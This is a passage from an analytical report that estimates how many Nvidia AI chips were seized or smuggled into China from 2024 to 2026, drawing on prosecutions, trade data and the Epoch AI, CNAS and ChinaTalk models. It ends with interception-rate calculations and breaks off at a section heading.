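The first order works out at $22,500 per chip and the full $160 million at about $22,900, so the figure is fairly stable. To estimate how many chips a sum of money represents, divide the value of the hardware by this price. If the entire $50 million was hardware:

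$50 million ÷ $23,200 = about 2,160 chips

An H100 and an H200 each count as one H100e, so this is also about 2,160 H100e. Counting only the $36 million of identified goods as hardware lowers the result to about 1,560.

The estimate has to use the price of bare boards, because that is what Hsu bought. Chinese traders charged $250,000 for a server with eight H200s, or $31,250 per chip, but that price also covers the rest of the machine and the seller's margin. Dividing $50 million by $31,250 gives 1,600 chips, a quarter fewer than the earlier estimate.

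It is safer to start from a count of boards or servers when one exists:

chips = servers or boards × chips in each

For Gatekeeper, this gives 256 chips in Atlanta and 728 in the 91 New Jersey boards that agents could identify by model. The total of 984 excludes the 23 boards they could not identify, as well as the servers and loose boxes.

### The Florida case

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Their alleged front was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a real estate deal. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the indictment describes four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. An A100 has about a third of the computing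 power of an H100, so the 400 chips amount to roughly 130 H100e.

Law enforcement disrupted the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supercomputers containing H100s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s, which strongly suggests it has them. It does not mention forfeiture of the HPE systems, and "disrupted" could mean either that agents seized them or that the deal fell through before anyone shipped them. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports only that authorities recovered some of the parts. If agents seized all ten systems and each held eight H100s, the total would be 130 chips instead of 50.

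Sources also describe the money in this case differently. The Justice Department says the defendants received over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. FOX 13 reports that the scheme earned nearly $4 million, while Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* gives $3.89 million as the total value of the transactions. Dividing this figure by the price of a chip would not give the number of chips exported or seized.

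### Taiwan and the rest of Asia

Taiwan has the largest documented seizure outside the United States, measured in computing power. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung brought charges involving 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chip, a newer version of the B200. They allege that 74 servers reached Chinese buyers and that authorities in Taiwan seized the other 56, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Fifty of the 74 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

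Taiwanese customs intercepted the 56 servers, whose papers declared Japan as the destination, according to Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*. If each held eight chips, the seizure comprised 448 B300s. A B300 is about as fast as a B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, so each counts as about 2.3 H100e:

56 servers × 8 chips × 2.3 = about 1,030 H100e

That is slightly more than the 984 identified chips from Gatekeeper, although the number of chips is less than half as large.

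Earlier coverage makes it easy to count this seizure twice. When the first arrests became public in May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China* reported that authorities had seized 50 servers bound for Hong Kong via Japan. The place, make of server and route all match the later indictment, so both almost certainly describe the same seizure, with the total corrected in the indictment.

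Singapore has a prominent prosecution but no seizure to add to the count. Police there acted on an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (2025). By then, the Dell and Supermicro servers had gone on to Malaysia. Japan and Hong Kong appear in the Taiwanese case as stops on the route, but neither seems to have announced a seizure.

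Malaysia's two airport seizures add 102 servers. The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026) reports that the stated value of the June shipment includes duties and taxes. AsiaOne does not say whether the October value also includes them.

### The documented seizures

The table dates each seizure by when officers stopped the goods, which can be months before the announcement. When the Justice Department announced Gatekeeper in December 2025, the department had already held most of the known hardware for more than six months.

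| Date | Place | Agency | Model | Number | Stated value | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | United States (ALX Solutions) | US customs | H100, plus RTX 4090 graphics cards | Not published | Not published | During export; seizure not confirmed |
| February 2025 | Atlanta | BIS | H100 or H200 | 32 boards | Not published | During export |
| May 2025 | New Jersey | BIS | H200, some unidentified | 91 identified boards, 23 unidentified, other units | $30.3 million | In a warehouse before export |
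| Probably 2025 | Not published (Florida case) | Not specified | H200 | 50 chips | Not published | Before export was complete |
| By May 2026 | Taiwan | Taiwanese customs | B300 | 56 servers | About $17.7 million, at prosecutors' price per server | Before leaving for Japan |
| June 5, 2026 | Kuala Lumpur airport | Malaysian customs | Not published | 72 servers | 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million) | In transit |
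| October 15, 2026 | Kuala Lumpur airport | Malaysian customs | Not published | 30 servers | 49.5 million ringgit (about $12.2 million) | In transit |

The evidence for the first row is the weakest. US customs officers checked the ALX shipment, but the public accounts do not include how many chips it held or whether the government kept them. Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China’s AI Factories* describes crates of undeclared accelerators in boxes marked as computer parts, but it does not give a number either.

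None of the rows records chips that authorities recovered after delivery to China, where American agents have no power to take them.

The table also omits the other cases that Malaysian customs links to the same syndicate, because it has published no quantities for them.

### Figures that do not measure seizures

The most common mistake is to count attempted exports as smuggled or seized chips. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a law firm's summary of Gatekeeper, says the network smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips out of the country, but the Justice Department's figure includes attempts. Adding that $160 million to the $50 million in seizures would probably count many of the seized goods twice.

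Some alleged smuggling attempts fail before there is any cargo to seize. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which prosecutors allege that three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with chips that needed a license for China. A company's compliance checks blocked the purchase, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. The orders are evidence of demand but don't count as seizures. Similarly, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment is the value of servers in an alleged export conspiracy and doesn't measure how many the government recovered.

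Estimates of the servers' value can differ even more than estimates of their number. Taiwan News reported in May 2026 that prosecutors put the market value of the Taiwanese servers at NT$10 million ($316,000) each. In December, *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026) put it at $4 million to $5 million each. The 56 seized servers would be worth about $18 million at the first price and $224 million to $280 million at the second.

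The prosecutors' figure is much more plausible. Focus Taiwan reports that a suspect who remains at large received more than $21.2 million from reselling the 74 servers that got through, or about $286,000 per server. The sale price may have been higher if he shared the revenue with others, but if each server was worth $4 million, he would have received only about 7 percent of its value. A price of several million dollars would fit a whole rack of connected servers better than a single server with eight chips.

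Even accurate resale prices can mislead, because the value of a seizure changes with the markup in China. If the markup rises from 30 to 50 percent, the resale value of an identical seizure rises by about 15 percent. The purchase price at the point of export is a steadier measure, and a count of chips by model is better still.

An increase in seizures may not mean that enforcement is improving. Suppose smugglers ship 10,000 chips one year and officers seize 500, and the next year they ship 40,000 and officers seize 1,000. Seizures have doubled, but the share of chips seized has fallen from 5% to 2.5%, and the number getting through has risen from 9,500 to 39,000.

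Changes in the law can also change the number of seizures. Malaysia's permit rule took effect in July 2025, so its officers could not have used it to stop the servers seized in June 2026 if they had arrived a year earlier. The US license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, in force since November 2026, may increase seizures in 2027 even if smuggling does not change.

### Low and high totals by year

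For 2024, the low estimate is zero, because nobody has confirmed that the government kept the ALX chips. The high estimate assumes that it kept 200 H100s, a guess based on ALX's known purchases from Supermicro.

The low estimate for 2025 includes the 984 identified Gatekeeper chips and the 50 H200s in Florida. The high estimate treats Gatekeeper's full $50 million as hardware and adds 80 H100s from the HPE systems.

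The number of servers seized in 2026 is known, but their contents are uncertain. Both estimates assume eight chips per server and include the Taiwanese B300s, although customs may have stopped those some time before the case became public. The low estimate assumes that the Malaysian servers from June, which were cheaper, held H20s and those from October held H200s. The high estimate assumes H200s in June and B200s in October. If the Malaysian servers held only four chips each, both estimates would fall by about 400 chips.

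| Year | Chips, low | Chips, high | H100e, low | H100e, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 2,300 | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 2026, to early December | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 2,200 |

Gatekeeper accounts for nearly all of the 2025 total, and the Taiwanese seizure accounts for between half and three quarters of the computing power seized in 2026. Because there are so few cases, a year's total can change by 1,000 H100e depending on whether one large investigation becomes public or stays sealed.

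## Estimating how many chips get through

Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. Analysts start with evidence of smuggling in court files, advertisements and trade statistics, then estimate how much smuggling leaves no evidence. The most detailed attempt is the April 2026 model by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

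Much of the method comes down to one division:

total smuggled = chips in known cases ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggled chips that authorities or journalists ever learn about, including after delivery. If they know of 100 chips, smugglers moved 400 at a detection rate of 25 percent, or 1,000 at a rate of 10 percent. An analyst can count the known chips from indictments, but the detection rate also depends on the number of undetected chips.

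### The known cases

Epoch AI listed alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and investigative journalism. It left out attempts it knew had failed, so the list excludes most of the chips that officers seized. The twelve entries range from a student with six chips to a scheme involving about 80,000. Together they total roughly 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

Two entries make up 89 percent of that computing power. The larger, at 141,000 H100e, is the case against Supermicro employees. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that the employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company and that most of those servers went to China. The only amount they specify as having reached China is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025.

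The other large entry is 111,000 H100e for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The estimate is based on the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, whose location was unknown. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Because so much of this is unproven, Epoch AI lowers its estimates from these cases. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips. It then allows for false or exaggerated reports by treating reports in general as 80 percent accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 percent.

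### The detection rate

The main text of the Epoch AI report gives a median detection rate of 25 percent, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note in the same report gives a median of 24.5 percent and a range of 10 to 60 percent. The note is probably closer to what the model used. Epoch AI draws some of its other inputs from lognormal distributions, in which the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. The geometric mean is 24.5 for 10 and 60, and 28.3 for 10 and 80. The mismatch barely affects the middle of the estimate, but a detection rate of 80 percent gives a total a quarter smaller than a rate of 60 percent.

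The figure comes from comparisons with other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud, and considers both crimes more similar to chip smuggling than drug smuggling is. One reason to expect a fairly high detection rate is that a repeat offender's records can reveal years of earlier shipments. Detection is therefore much easier than interception, which requires officers to find the goods in transit.

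The comparison could be off in either direction. Tax authorities can demand records from the people they suspect, whereas American investigators cannot search an office in Shenzhen, so the detection rate for chips could be lower. But this estimate needs the share of chips detected, and large schemes are easier to notice than small ones. Suppose one scheme moves 50,000 chips and nine others move 1,000 each. If investigators find only the big one, they have detected 10 percent of the schemes and 85 percent of the chips. Two cases dominate the list, so a rate taken from studies that count offenders could be much too low.

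The detected share of the chips smuggled in 2025 should rise over the next few years, because similar investigations may be under way that are not yet public. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

### A simplified calculation

The diversion side of the model can be approximated by hand, using the midpoint of each range:

1. Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 = about 106,000 H100e
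2. Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = about 55,000 H100e
3. The other ten cases: about 30,000 H100e
4. Sum: about 191,000 H100e
5. Discount for inaccurate reports: 191,000 × 0.8 = about 153,000 H100e
6. Division by the detection rate: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 = about 612,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own median estimate on this side is 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total to show how the totals are distributed. A calculation using midpoints can only approximate this result.

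They are good enough to show which assumption matters most. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others at their midpoints.

| Input | Range | Total, in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% down to 10% | 255,000 to 1,530,000 |
| Missing Megaspeed chips that reached China | None to all 50,000 | 430,000 to 790,000 |
| Accuracy of the reports | 61% to 94% | 470,000 to 720,000 |
| Supermicro servers that reached China | Half to all | 500,000 to 720,000 |

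Varying the detection rate changes the estimate sixfold, while varying any other input changes it less than twofold. Most of the uncertainty on this side of the model therefore comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI took from research on tax and fraud.

When a new case comes to light, the detection rate rises along with the count of known chips, because the newly found chips had been among the undetected ones. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, relays a report by The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know the executive, and some of the chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought. Adding all 240,000 to the list and still dividing by 25 percent would wrongly raise the total by nearly a million chips. Epoch AI estimates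 that smugglers moved 466,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, about 309,000 more than its list contains, so the new case could fit inside that remainder without changing the total.

### Counting sellers in China

The model's other side starts in China, where sellers advertise openly. The calculation is:

chips smuggled = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers

Journalists supplied most of the evidence. The Wall Street Journal found at least 70 distributors in 2024. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

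For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. These ranges largely follow CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The geometric midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so:

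75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 = about 143,000 chips

This calculation uses a typical seller, but a few very large sellers pull the average well above that. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, the average is about 2,700 chips per seller and the total is 247,000. The better figure depends on whether sellers' volumes rise and fall together. Epoch AI assumes they partly do, so its result falls between the two.

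Fewer reports counted sellers for 2025, so Epoch AI widens its range to between 20 and 200 sellers. It also allows for much larger sellers from April to July, when the H20 was unavailable, because the Financial Times had reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Over both years, this side of the model has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

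The estimate that 82 percent of chips pass through sellers may be too high. Epoch AI chose a high figure partly because every known case of diversion had involved middlemen. But a Chinese company that sets up its own front company abroad has no reason to advertise, so journalists would be less likely to find it. If the share is 57 percent, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the estimated total is 44 percent higher.

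Counting sellers may also give too high a total. Several sellers can advertise the same stock, and some may have none. Not all the chips on offer stay in China, either. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

### Combining the two sides

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a Chinese user, so the two sides of the model estimate the same quantity. Epoch AI averages random draws from both, giving more weight to the diversion side, where it has more cases with specific quantities. This produces the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

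The combined median is 660,000, higher than the 530,000 median of the side with more weight. This happens because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging lets a high draw on one side pull up an ordinary draw on the other. Averaging also makes extreme results rarer. A very low average requires low draws on both sides, so the low end of the combined range is above the low end of either side.

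The narrower range is justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent, and they probably are not. Five of the twelve cases appear in both sets of evidence. The chips the Financial Times traced to Chinese sellers in mid-2025 may also include some from the Supermicro case. If a newspaper exaggerated a deal, the error could affect both sides. The diversion side's range of 180,000 to 1.6 million may better reflect what is known.

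Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, but they are of little use for judging enforcement. For 2024, it divided its annual total among the quarters in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier, so a drop in those figures after a large seizure would not show whether the seizure had worked.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS's June 2025 estimate covers only 2024. It puts the likely number of smuggled chips between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The model includes two routes into China. In one, front companies buy small quantities from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large quantities directly from server makers or chip companies, and divert some of the chips.

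CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips and card listings 400. These figures implied about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. It treated every chip in the CNAS median for 2024 as an H100, then added the median from its own simulation for 2025, which was 312,000 H100e. The total for the two years is 452,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 193,500 to about 1.3 million. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, which must be a mistake, since the article covers all of 2025 and mentions the Supermicro case.

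| | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | Not covered | 103,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 216,000 | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The CNAS row uses Epoch AI's rerun of the CNAS model. The medians in the Epoch AI row do not add up exactly because the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure in H100e is higher than the CNAS one because CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were older, slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30 percent more chips than ChinaTalk but 54 percent more computing power, because it thinks that about half were Blackwell chips.

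The three estimates in the table are similar, but they share many of their inputs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale side uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and volumes. CNAS relied on a handful of news investigations that Epoch AI also uses. If the CNAS ranges are wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

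A single case can also change an estimate. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro charges. The charges raised it by 30 percent, although the smuggling was already over.

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, instead estimated China's total from how much computing power its AI models need, and got nearly the same figure, about 2.8 million H100e. This is a useful check on the total but a weak one on the smuggling estimate, because smuggling makes up only 16 percent of the total. If smuggling were twice as high, the total would still be well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

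Estimates also differ in their units, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which unit it uses. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That could be Epoch AI's 466,000 chips or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), which are close in number but measure different quantities.

### Mirror trade data

Customs statistics offer a check that does not depend on the same news reports. When goods move from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. Comparing the two records is called mirror analysis, and a large gap between them can point to smuggling.

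Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* dates the finding to September 17, 2026, five months after the smuggling model came out.

Smuggling through Malaysia could easily produce such a gap. The exporter has a reason to hide the servers from Malaysian and American officials, and can declare them as computer components or move them through a free trade zone. The importer in China generally had no reason to hide them before the Chinese customs checks of autumn 2025. So the same server could be missing from Malaysia's figures but appear correctly in China's.

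At the 2025 Chinese price of $250,000 for a server with eight H200s, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 12,800 servers, or about 102,000 H100e. If the servers held B200s and cost $400,000 each, it would equal 8,000 servers, or about 147,000 H100e. These estimates are 15 to 22 percent of Epoch AI's median. Malaysia would be a major route at that volume, but only if the whole gap consists of smuggled AI servers.

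Much of the gap could have innocent causes:

- **Routing.** China generally records the country where goods were made, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. If a Malaysian factory sends servers to a distributor in Singapore or Hong Kong, which sells them to China, Malaysia records no export to China but China records an import from Malaysia.
- **Transit.** Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may be missing from Malaysia's export figures, even when the trade is lawful.
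- **Classification.** A Malaysian exporter may file a partly assembled machine as computer parts, and a Chinese officer may record it as a server.
- **Valuation and timing.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

Valuation and timing can explain only a small part. Servers are worth so much per kilogram that freight adds little, and delays mostly cancel out over two years. Routing is a stronger explanation, because Malaysia has large server factories. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in Johor in 2023, and that Supermicro's new plant there began shipping at the end of 2024, with capacity for up to 5,000 racks a month. Many of the products from these factories may contain no restricted chips. Servers with H20s could also go to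 China without a US license until April 2025.

An analyst could test the routing explanation by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong exceed what those places recorded as imports for their own use. Prices would also help, because servers worth $250,000 or more each are much more likely to hold AI chips than servers worth $10,000, and both have the same standard commodity code.

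The trade figures also leave out a lot of smuggling. They would miss chips carried in luggage, chips falsely described in both the export and import records, and chips that China records as coming from Taiwan or Thailand. The $3.2 billion figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for smuggling as a whole.

Malaysia's import figures need to be interpreted with the same care. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Some of the additional hardware may have gone on to China, but technology companies were building many data centers in Malaysia. Two months of imports at the March 2025 rate would exceed the two-year gap with China, so most of the hardware could have stayed in Malaysia without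 changing the gap.

### Chinese procurement records

Public contracts can show that particular institutions acquired restricted chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined contracts from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026 and counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, for universities and research institutions. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor as of June 2026.

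The chips were often a small part of a large order for many products, which makes them hard to find. Some of the evidence is weaker than a delivery record. C4ADS lists a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, but the university had not yet awarded it. An A800 could also have entered China lawfully before the rules changed in November 2023.

In the trade data, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, and the average shipment was worth $268,000, or about one server. At the Chinese server price, the total value corresponds to about 430 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025.

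C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents. A careful exporter would leave the model out of the customs description, and private AI companies, unlike universities, do not have to publish their purchases. The records are good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but no one can estimate a national total from them without knowing what share of purchases they cover.

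### Nvidia's position

For years, Nvidia insisted there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. It told the Financial Times that building data centers from smuggled products was "a losing proposition". The newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia knew of or took part in the sales.

Alan Hao Hsu's guilty plea makes the first claim hard to maintain. The second is about how useful the chips are once they arrive. ChinaTalk agrees that it is unclear how well smuggled chips work in large clusters, which Nvidia would not service, but says other engineers may be able to fix them. Even if many of the chips sit idle, they still count as smuggled.

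Nvidia now disputes the number of missing Megaspeed chips, which came from its own audit in late 2025, carried out at the US government's request. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had counted every one. Nvidia has not published how many chips it found in the warehouses. Two of the eight data center operators it said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

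If Nvidia is right, the simplified estimate above falls from 612,000 to about 430,000 H100e. An outside audit could settle whether it is. In November 2026 the firm at the center of the controversy announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit's value will depend on who conducts it and whether they check serial numbers, because a warehouse can have the right number of servers even if some of the originals have been replaced.

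### What is known about 2026

None of the three models covers 2026. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. But that estimate covers all the computing power China has accumulated, including rented chips that never entered the country, so we can't use it to work out the number of chips smuggled in 2026.

Epoch AI considers the outlook unclear, though it notes that the recent disruption of several major smuggling operations may help reduce the flow. Looser rules could also reduce demand for smuggled H200s, but few licensed chips have arrived. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China between December 2025 and early November 2026. Because the newest chips are faster, smugglers could move fewer chips than in 2025 and still bring in more computing power. For now, the best guess for 2026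 is probably Epoch AI's 2025 median of 480,000 H100e, with a wider range than its 189,000 to 1.3 million.

Trade statistics for the year will be hard to use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If they all move at once, they could hide any trace of smuggling in the data. The number is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the $23,200 per chip that Hsu paid, 600,000 H200s would cost about $14 billion, nearly six times the licensed Hopper sales to China that Nvidia reported for its third quarter.

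### Data that would narrow the range

Better information about the detection rate would help most, and governments could get it by checking a random sample of chips after delivery. If inspectors picked 1,000 servers at random from all those sold to buyers in Southeast Asia and could not find 100 of them, the missing share would be 10 percent, give or take about 2 points. If the region had bought 50,000 servers, between 4,000 and 6,000 would be missing. Some of these might not have gone to China, but the estimate would still be a far better starting point than a comparison with tax evasion.

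The sample has to be random. Inspectors usually have good reason to visit the most suspicious buyers first, but the share of chips missing among those buyers would overstate the share missing across the region. Location verification, which lets a chip's owner prove roughly where it is, could make large samples much cheaper. CNAS has recommended that chip designers add it through software, and Tavenner reports growing interest among US policymakers. Inspectors would still need to visit owners who did not respond, since a server can be offline for ordinary reasons.

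Serial numbers would allow another method, which biologists use to count animals they cannot see all at once. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second group and check how many already have marks. For chips, investigators could take one list of serial numbers from export cases and another from goods on sale in China. If the first list had 1,000 chips, the second had 500, and 125 appeared on both, the estimated total would be:

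1,000 × 500 ÷ 125 = 4,000 chips

The export cases would then have covered 25 percent of the chips, a detection rate based on data about the chips themselves. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a chip more likely to be on the other. Large sellers attract both police and reporters, so the overlap would probably be too big and the estimated total too low. That total would still be useful as a minimum, but Epoch AI cannot calculate one now because public reports rarely include serial numbers.

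## Whether seizures keep up with diversion and reduce supply

Authorities probably seized less than 1 percent of the AI chips that smugglers tried to move to China between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, seizures add less than 1 percent to the cost of a delivered chip, while reported resale prices are 28 to 106 percent above the chips' purchase price. Seizures would have to become dozens of times more common to make smuggling unprofitable. They can still disrupt smuggling more than the low rate suggests if they lead to arrests or delay chips long enough for the chips to lose value.

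### The interception rate

The interception rate is the share of chips in the smuggling trade that officers stop on the way:

interception rate = chips seized in transit ÷ (chips seized in transit + chips that got through)

The table combines the documented seizures with Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips reached China, using the 2025 estimate for 2026 as well. The last column pairs the lowest seizure total with the highest flow estimate, and the highest seizure total with the lowest flow estimate.

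| Year | Seized, in H100e | Got through, in H100e (90% range) | Rate at the median flow | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 to 200 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 0 to 0.1% | 0 to 0.3% |
| 2025 | 1,000 to 2,300 | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) | 0.2 to 0.5% | 0.1 to 1.2% |
| 2026, to early December | 1,400 to 2,200 | 480,000 (assumed) | 0.3 to 0.5% | 0.1 to 1.2% or wider |

Counting chips instead of computing power gives a higher seizure rate for 2025, 0.4 to 0.8 percent, because about half of the smuggled chips were fast Blackwells, while nearly all of those known to have been seized were older Hoppers.

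The 2025 rate would be lower if it counted only chips that were strictly "in transit" when seized. Agents found the New Jersey boards in a warehouse before export, and without them the low estimate falls to about 300 chips, or 0.06 percent. The 2026 rate may also be too high, since Malaysian customs has not named the destination country of the servers it seized. If they were not going to China, only the Taiwanese seizure counts, and the rate is about 0.2 percent.

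Unannounced seizures would raise the seizure rate, but for it to reach 5 percent in 2025, authorities would have had to seize about 25,000 H100e, at least eleven times the publicly known total. At the price Alan Hao Hsu paid in the Gatekeeper case, that many H100s would have cost nearly $600 million. Governments could hardly have kept seizures on that scale secret.

The flow estimate could also be wrong because Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), published on December 8, adds a defendant, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case. Prosecutors now allege that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, whereas Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the front company in the earlier indictment as separate. Dropping Megaspeed's missing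 chips entirely might cut the 2025 flow estimate by about 30 percent, which would raise that year's rate to between 0.3 and 0.7 percent. However, the new charges also make it more likely that Megaspeed's chips did go to China.

### Checks against one route and single cases

Malaysia allows a rough check that does not depend on Epoch AI's smuggling model. Its customs service seized servers worth about $13 million in June 2026, by the estimate in The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*, and $12.2 million in October. Together that is about $25 million. The gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records was $3.2 billion over 2024 and 2025:

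$25 million ÷ $3.2 billion = about 0.8%

The gap covers two years and the seizures fall in one, so their ratio is not an interception rate. The seizures equal about 1.5 percent of an average year's gap of $1.6 billion, or about 3 percent if half of the gap has innocent causes. The share would be lower if smuggling through Malaysia doubled in 2026. All these estimates are low, though higher than the worldwide rate, as one might expect in a country that has a permit rule for transit and uses it.

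Prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware. That is nine times the 102 servers that Malaysian officers seized at the airport in 2026. At eight chips each, the 917 servers would hold about 7,300 chips, more than the total from all documented seizures worldwide since January 2024.

Rates calculated from prosecuted cases are much higher. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts roughly $974 million in chips and servers across four US cases. The government seized at most about $51 million of hardware in those cases, or about 5 percent of the total. The $974 million denominator mixes different things, including attempted exports and wire payments, but the larger problem is that it omits schemes investigators never found.

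The Taiwanese case shows the same bias more strongly. Authorities there stopped 56 of the ring's 130 servers, or 43 percent. The share for an average ring is probably lower, because a ring that loses nothing is much less likely to end up in court.

### Keeping pace with growth

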